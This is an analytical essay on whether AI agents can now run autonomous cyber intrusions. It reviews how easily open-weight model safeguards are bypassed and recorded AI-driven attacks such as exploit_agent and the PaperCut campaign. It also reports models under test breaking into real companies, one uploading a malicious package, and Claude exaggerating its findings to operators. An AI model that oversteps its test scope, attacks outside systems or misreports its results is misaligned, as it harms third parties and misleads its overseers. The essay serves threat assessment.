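Carlini and colleagues left governments out of their economic argument because they reasoned that states attempting sophisticated attacks already have all the resources they need, so the AI models of 2025 would add little. The cost model supports this, since saving $2,000 of labour matters little to an agency that could lose $1 million each time defenders detect it.

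Agencies also have to answer for what their tools do. An agent that accidentally entered an ally's network or shut down a hospital could cause a diplomatic crisis, so an agency that wants to avoid one has reason to make a person approve important steps. The summer's accidents, in which models under test broke into real companies, probably added to concern about such mistakes.

Some governments may already be using autonomous tools for intrusions. Booz Allen Hamilton says that by mid-August suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous capabilities against several government organisations in an Asian country. People may still have been involved, because Booz Allen also describes AI as carrying out much of an intrusion while people step in at critical points. Even so, the reported attacks are evidence against the idea that states will avoid such tools altogether.

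A state risks rare exploits in only some of its operations. An agency that wants routine emails from dozens of poorly protected ministries can use public exploits and rented servers, and it loses little if some of the ministries notice. Its risks in that job are closer to a criminal's. It would have more reason to keep an experienced operator for a network where it has hidden for years.

AI could also reduce some of an agency's losses. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Such an exploit could let an attacker read files on the computer of someone who merely visits a web page, according to *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament,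 Edelman and Barry, 2026).

An agency that can replace a burned exploit for $1,000 has less to lose than one that needs months of expert work. But these exploits are a weak substitute for a zero-day because they stop working once users receive the update. The agency also loses its access and secrecy if it is detected. Even if the loss in the invented example fell from $1 million to $100,000, the agent would cost about $600,000 per success and the human operator $80,000.

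### Getting hold of a capable model

All these costs apply only if the attacker can use a suitable AI model. Developers of closed models, which run only on machines the developer or its partners control, can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts. In the cost model, these safeguards make each attempt more expensive and less likely to succeed.

Safeguards work well only if they are hard to get around. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. Even at 64%, an attacker would need only about 50% more tries than with no safeguards, which adds almost nothing to the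 cost of an intrusion.

Other open-weight models may not refuse hacking tasks at all. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks either. Anyone who downloads such a model can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it.

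Attackers can use paid models for free through stolen accounts. In October, attackers broke into accounts on OpenCode, an AI coding platform, affecting 1.4% of its users. Forlini reports that they spent the users' money, in some cases as much as $1,700. That would pay for 20 attempts at AISI's range with Opus 4.6, at $85 each. Any ban would fall on the account's real owner.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When an agent attacked Hugging Face in July, the company first tried to use a closed model for help, but the model's security restrictions blocked the request. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2.

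For attackers who can't get past the safeguards on closed models, how soon autonomous intrusion becomes possible depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated that lag at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's index of cyber skill, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By then, the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

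AISI's July estimate was slightly shorter, at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Claude Mythos 5, which it roughly matched on AISI's new ranges. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from the newsletter Risky Business, had already argued in June that it was no longer possible to keep these capabilities from malicious users.

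Some attackers may wait less than the full lag, because they don't rely only on open models. The hacker who breached about 100 companies used Claude Code as well as DeepSeek. But the lag still matters for harder targets. In AISI's December tests, neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could complete Zero Energy, which two OpenAI models had solved with their safeguards switched off. Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027.

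## What recorded attacks show and how each side reads them

Some attackers already have models that can do useful work unattended. Since November 2025, AI companies and security firms have described several attacks that relied on such models. In the summer of 2026, models being tested also broke into real companies by accident. People who expect autonomous intrusion soon and people who doubt it mostly cite the same cases.

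### Anthropic's 30 targets and a disputed percentage

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic said AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Claude looked for weaknesses, tested exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by how valuable it seemed.

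The operation was highly automated but not autonomous, because people chose the targets, built the harness and, by Anthropic's estimate, stepped in for four to six important decisions per campaign. They decided when to move from studying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and what data to copy.

The share of the work done by AI is also a poor measure of who controlled an intrusion. If an intrusion takes 1,000 actions and a person decides on five of them, AI has done 99.5 percent of the work by count, but those five decisions may have prevented mistakes that would have ended the intrusion. The group's operators reserved for themselves the decisions that are hardest to undo in a live network.

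Many practitioners doubted the report. Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that let other companies check whether the same group attacked them. Kevin Beaumont complained about this, and Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender said the report made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why models would obey attackers so readily when everyone else gets refusals and nonsense. Others pointed out that the attackers mostly used freely available testing tools, which people have automated with scripts for years.

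Tentler's doubt is now the weakest objection, since attackers can download capable models that refuse nothing. The complaint about evidence is harder to answer, because the 80 to 90 percent figure comes from logs that only Anthropic holds. Anthropic also sells the model and gets some benefit from a story about the model's power and the company's vigilance. But Anthropic admitted in the report that Claude had exaggerated its findings, claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret. This admission makes the account more believable, because an advertisement would probably have left it out. It also suggests that the operators had to check Claude's work.

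Organisations like the targets usually have monitoring. If these did, the few successes would be relevant to attacks on a monitored organisation of the attacker's choosing (case 3). But Anthropic said little about the targets' defences, so readers can't judge from the campaign how well Claude coped with a security team.

### A zero-day that may never have been used

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. Prominent criminals had worked together on a plan to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication on a popular web-based system administration tool, but the criminals would still have needed a valid password for each victim. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks this may have stopped the attack before the exploit was used on a real victim.

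Google inferred AI's role from the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and a made-up severity score. These traces are better evidence that AI wrote the exploit than that it found the flaw, though Google has high confidence that AI helped with both. Google doesn't think the criminals used its Gemini models.

The flaw came from a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, not from a memory error. Google says that models are getting better at detecting when code contradicts its developer's intent, but still struggle with large companies' complicated access rules. That supports the view that models are better at finding bugs than at what an intruder needs to do after getting in.

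Other activity in the same report came closer to a targeted intrusion. A suspected China-linked attacker used two agentic tools against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. One tool recorded what it learned about the target and used that record to choose its next step. Google describes the attacker finding and confirming weaknesses, but not a successful break-in. Google also saw attackers using agents with deliberately vulnerable practice systems, apparently to rehearse exploits on their own machines and make them more reliable before using them.

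The report also describes PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that used a Gemini model to choose its next actions on an infected phone and then carried them out, without a person directing each one. But company networks vary much more than phone menus do, because each network has many arrangements of its own.

### Thousands of passwords in six hours

Google's September report described a faster and more independent operation. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes an attacker, probably after money, who broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and assembled a group of agents there from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt, and instructions with prepared playbooks for scanning and collecting passwords. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours.

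The agents fixed their own errors and changed internet addresses without an operator. But people had already done much of the thinking. By this account, the attacker broke into the first network before building the system, and the agents then followed playbooks. The autonomous part was therefore the collection campaign that followed the first break-in. The more detailed the playbooks were, the less the agents had to work out for themselves.

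The operation was also somewhat stealthy, because its traffic came from the first victim's own addresses and looked legitimate. That stealth came from where the attacker had placed the agents, so it is little evidence that they could have hidden by their own judgement. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated the case, so the evidence comes from a real intrusion and not just from a model's chat logs.

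John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said in a statement quoted by ITPro that criminals like these "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". If he is right, many criminals will have little reason to make their agents harder to detect.

Running agents in somebody else's cloud also makes the victim pay for them. Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers deliberately target AI models to steal credentials and take over companies' cloud environments. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, with total charges reaching $1 million in the worst cases. At $85 a run, $100,000 would pay for nearly 1,200 attempts at AISI's 32-step range with Claude Opus 4.6. This weakens Rob T. Lee's argument that the need for computing power limits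 AI agents, at least until the victim notices the charges.

### Hundreds of print servers

The campaign against PaperCut, an Australian maker of software that manages office printing, is the best public example of agents attacking at scale. In late August 2026, attackers combined two previously unknown flaws in its servers. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that security researchers, including a team at Huntress, used language models to write working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. A much larger campaign began four days after disclosure.

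GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* counted 440 compromised PaperCut servers in 48 countries. They belonged to 395 organisations (Markovic, 2026, *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*), and nearly half were tied to education (Ticong, 2026, *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries*). Schools and universities often have small security teams, and every victim had an exposed server with a publicly known flaw. Some victims may still have been reasonably well run, because four days is not a long time to leave a print server unpatched.

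In one burst, the attacker compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. At that pace, all 395 would have taken about 16 minutes. The rate comes from many agents working side by side, so it doesn't measure how quickly one agent can get through a single network. A conventional script can also attack many servers at once if it already has a working exploit. AI seems to have helped more with supporting work. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) reports that the attackers used language models to test known vulnerabilities and compile lists of targets.

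From one of the compromised machines, the attacker took minutes to gain domain administrator rights, which give control of a whole Windows network. Sophos's average time for attackers just to reach Active Directory is 3 hours 24 minutes. This incident is the closest thing on public record to a real takeover of a small, unmonitored network (case 2). But this was one network out of hundreds and may have been unusually easy, and no published account establishes whether anyone was monitoring it.

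It is also unclear how much of the work people did. The summary of The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026) describes "AI-assisted workflows" by a suspected Russian-speaking attacker. The headline suggests that the agents were in charge, but the summary could describe a person with very good tools. *Inside a PaperCut Attacker's AI Toolkit*, which the security company Hunt.io published in October, reconstructs an operation from directories that an attacker had left open to the internet, which contained written instructions for agents. An intrusion still meets the definition of autonomous if a person writes the instructions beforehand and then leaves the agents alone, but not if the person rewrites them whenever an agent gets stuck.

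### What exploit_agent did without a person

Until November, Google was fairly cautious in its claims about autonomous attacks. Its threat intelligence chief, Sandra Joyce, said in April that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale had not yet been widely observed (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). The company's September report found no fully autonomous attack systems in use against real targets. At the end of October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave advice on stopping what it called "highly-automated intrusions". On 16 November, Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived".

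The main evidence was a system that Google found on an exposed server and named exploit_agent. It wrote exploits from newly released patches for popular web applications and launched them at sites that might not have installed the patches, without human approval at any step. A person must have set it up and apparently chose the targets, which were mostly French media, entertainment and education websites. The system's attacks fit the definition of an autonomous intrusion, at least up to the break-in.

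Riley reports that Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to work from patches than to hunt for zero-days. The victims could therefore include sites that are not badly neglected. A site whose owner patches every Friday would be exposed for most of a week to an attacking system that starts work as soon as the patch appears.

It is less certain how autonomous the attack was after the break-in. News reports called it end-to-end, but Google, as quoted by Otto, described only the automation of "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee gave Information Age a similarly limited description, from finding the flaw to gaining unauthorised access. The server also held stolen data and scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords, keeping access to websites and removing other attackers' means of access. The attack therefore continued after the break-in,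 but the scripts don't show whether an agent or a person decided when to run them.

Google didn't disclose how many organisations the system had breached, as Matthews notes. Without that number and the number of failed attempts, we can't tell how reliable its exploits were. But the case does prove that attackers have used such a system, so unattended exploitation of many websites (case 1) is possible in practice.

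Google linked the system to Russian speakers because of comments in the code. One was an instruction to the user to enter access keys "right here, not in the chat". That sounds like someone advising a customer, or a coding assistant talking to its user. If someone built the system for customers, other people may be running copies of it.

### Stealth for speed

Google also said that the new attack tools are faster but easier to detect, because they leave traces that security teams can recognise. Some of their exploits also fail, as most of the hundreds of PHP exploits did. Google expects later versions to be harder to detect.

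The remark supports two different forecasts. Attackers may have chosen speed because they want easy victims and don't care who notices. In that case, they could build quieter agents as soon as they wanted them. Or the agents may be noisy because they can't predict which of their actions will attract attention, in which case attackers would have to wait for better models or build a much better harness.

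There is evidence for each explanation. Several of the frameworks that attackers have adopted were made for authorised testing, where the tester often has no need to hide, so some of their noise may be left over from that use. But Dawson and Wood reported that agents made careless mistakes in real tests even when explicitly told to avoid them, which suggests that asking for stealth is not enough. Most likely, the answer is a mixture, and developers will be able to remove the most obvious traces quickly but will take longer to fix the errors of judgement.

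Attackers have also used these tools against victims that they probably chose. One attacker used the framework Cairn during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Cairn automated separate steps of that intrusion, but nothing in Google's account suggests that it ran the whole intrusion. Another attacker used a customised version of PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia from late August to early October. Otto adds that a group linked to China was building an automated framework, probably for espionage.

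### The break-ins nobody ordered

Some of the clearest examples of AI getting into real systems without a human operator were accidents in summer 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a pre-release hacking test. Hugging Face was not a neglected target, since it had a security operation capable of investigating the attack. Otto says the agents didn't appear to be aiming at specific targets.

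*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* reviews four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests after being told, and perhaps believing, that they were in a simulation. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, a method that can reach many victims through one shared component. Anthropic concluded that the models had ignored signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

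In its own tests, AISI counted 19 actions that the testers hadn't intended, in 10 of 122 runs (about 8 percent). This is one of the few figures with a known number of attempts, but it doesn't show how many of those actions gained access to anything, or how often a model would succeed if an attacker ordered it to break in.

These accidents are clearer evidence about autonomy than most criminal cases. Nobody steered the models toward the victims, and a developer can read the full log of its own test, while an investigator has to reconstruct a criminal's methods from what is left behind. The accidents also show that skill from test networks carries over to real systems at least sometimes.

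The incidents are weaker evidence of whether models can carry out difficult intrusions. Most of the models got in by basic means, and a model with no particular target will tend to end up in whichever system is easiest to enter. The models also weren't trying to hide, so the incidents can't show how well they would do it. The incidents are closest to opportunistic intrusions, even when the victim was a large company.

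### The cases against the five questions

The table rates how much evidence each case provides that AI can overcome the obstacle in each column. The last column instead rates the evidence that attackers benefit from removing the operator.

| Case | Bug-finding skill carries over | Exploits work first time | Gets past EDR and staff | Learns the network and finishes | Gain from removing the operator |
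|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, November 2025 | Some, with people approving key steps | Weak, mostly ready-made tools | Weak, defences unknown | Some, but with false claims of success | Some, though operators stayed |
| AI-developed zero-day, May 2026 | None | Weak, perhaps never used | None | None | None |
| Six-hour password campaign, September 2026 | Weak, agents had playbooks | None | Weak, traffic came from a victim's addresses | Weak | Strong on speed |
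| PaperCut campaign, September 2026 | Some, once as far as control of a network | Some, but failures unknown | Weak | Some, in one network | Strong on scale, though scripts can do part of it |
| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Some, as far as the break-in | Weak, successes unknown | None, tools noisy | Weak | Strong, it never has to wait for a person |
| Accidents, summer 2026 | Some | Weak, mostly basic means | Weak, no attempt to hide | Some | None |

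The evidence is weakest, by a small margin, in the column for EDR and staff. No case in the table documents an unattended agent beating an alert security team. The evidence on exploit reliability is only slightly stronger, mainly because just one case has a known failure rate. The hacker who breached about 100 companies failed about 92 percent of the time.

### Has the barrier fallen, or only its easiest part?

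People who think the barrier has fallen can point to how quickly the missing capabilities have appeared. In November 2025, operators still approved each important step. A year later, a criminal system went from a patch to a break-in without human supervision. Agents have since taken over whole test networks, and the PaperCut attacker controlled at least one real network within minutes. In their view, the parts of an autonomous intrusion now exist, and attackers only have to connect them. Vanderlee told Information Age that agents already "autonomously explore multiple attack paths" and fix their own errors, and called the change a critical inflection point for defenders.

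The argument is strong for networks where nobody responds to an attack, but weaker for monitored ones, because connecting the parts doesn't supply an ability that none of them has shown. For example, combining an agent that breaks into a website in seconds with one that takes over an unwatched test network doesn't produce an agent that can evade a bank's security staff.

Sceptics reply that attackers have automated only the easiest part. Even Hultquist, whose employer announced the new era, says attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced state attackers keep an advantage in long, sophisticated operations against chosen targets. He expects AI to matter more to small criminal groups, which can use it for work that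 once required a specialist.

The cases fit this reading better. Humans were most involved where the attackers cared which organisation they got into. The spies Anthropic reported kept control of the important decisions, and the aerospace intruder used the framework for separate steps. The agents had the most freedom in the PaperCut and exploit_agent campaigns, where one victim was about as good as another. This is also to be expected, since a failure matters little to an attacker with hundreds of other targets.

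But this pattern could mean either that agents can't yet run targeted intrusions or that attackers don't trust them to. The Anthropic case is also more than a year old, and its operators were supervising a model much weaker than today's. Sceptics can fairly say that nobody has demonstrated an autonomous intrusion into a well-monitored organisation of the attacker's choosing, but the lack of a demonstration doesn't show that nobody could carry one out.

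### What the record leaves out

Much of this evidence came to light through luck or attackers' carelessness. Google learned about exploit_agent because its operator left a server exposed, and Hunt.io could study a PaperCut attacker because the attacker left directories open. Anthropic saw the espionage campaign because the group used Anthropic's model. A careful attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines would avoid being discovered in any of these ways.

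Quiet operations are also, by definition, harder to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers ran 100 noisy AI operations and 100 quiet ones, and investigators found half of the noisy ones and 2 percent of the quiet ones. The public would hear about 50 noisy operations and two quiet ones, and conclude that AI attacks are almost always noisy.

The absence of known quiet cases is stronger evidence if such cases are likely to be discovered. The next table compares a world with 10 quiet AI operations to one with 100, assuming each discovery is independent.

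| Chance of discovering each quiet operation | Chance of finding none if there are 10 | Chance of finding none if there are 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 13% |
| 0.2% | 98% | 82% |

Suppose there have been either 10 or 100 quiet AI-run operations. If investigators find 2 percent of such operations, they are about six times as likely to find none if there were 10 as if there were 100, so finding none is fairly good evidence that these operations are rare. If investigators find only 0.2 percent, finding none is almost no evidence either way. Nobody knows the real detection rate for AI-run operations, so well-informed people can disagree about what the lack of recorded cases means.

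Investigators may discover an intrusion without recognising that AI ran it. An investigator who finds a quiet intrusion after six months sees stolen passwords and copied files, much as if a person had done it. The record could therefore be missing the most capable agents, either because nobody noticed their intrusions or because nobody realised that AI had carried them out.

Commercial interests, on the other hand, give companies a reason to overstate AI's role in attacks. Google sells both AI models and incident response, and when it issued its November warning, it also said it was developing AI security tools. GreyNoise and Hunt.io sell information about attackers, so a campaign by "hundreds of AI agents" is better publicity for them than one by a person with scripts. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models. These interests are a good reason to check whether the details support the headline,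 which they only partly do for exploit_agent, but they don't make the cases false. Google's change of mind is also more credible because it had previously said it had *not* seen autonomous attacks.

The reports also arrive late. Google's September report, which found no fully autonomous attack systems, covered the second quarter. Before it came out, attackers began exploiting PaperCut's flaws, and the accidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened. A statement that nobody has seen a certain kind of attack can therefore be several months out of date when published, and the delay may be much longer for covert intrusions.
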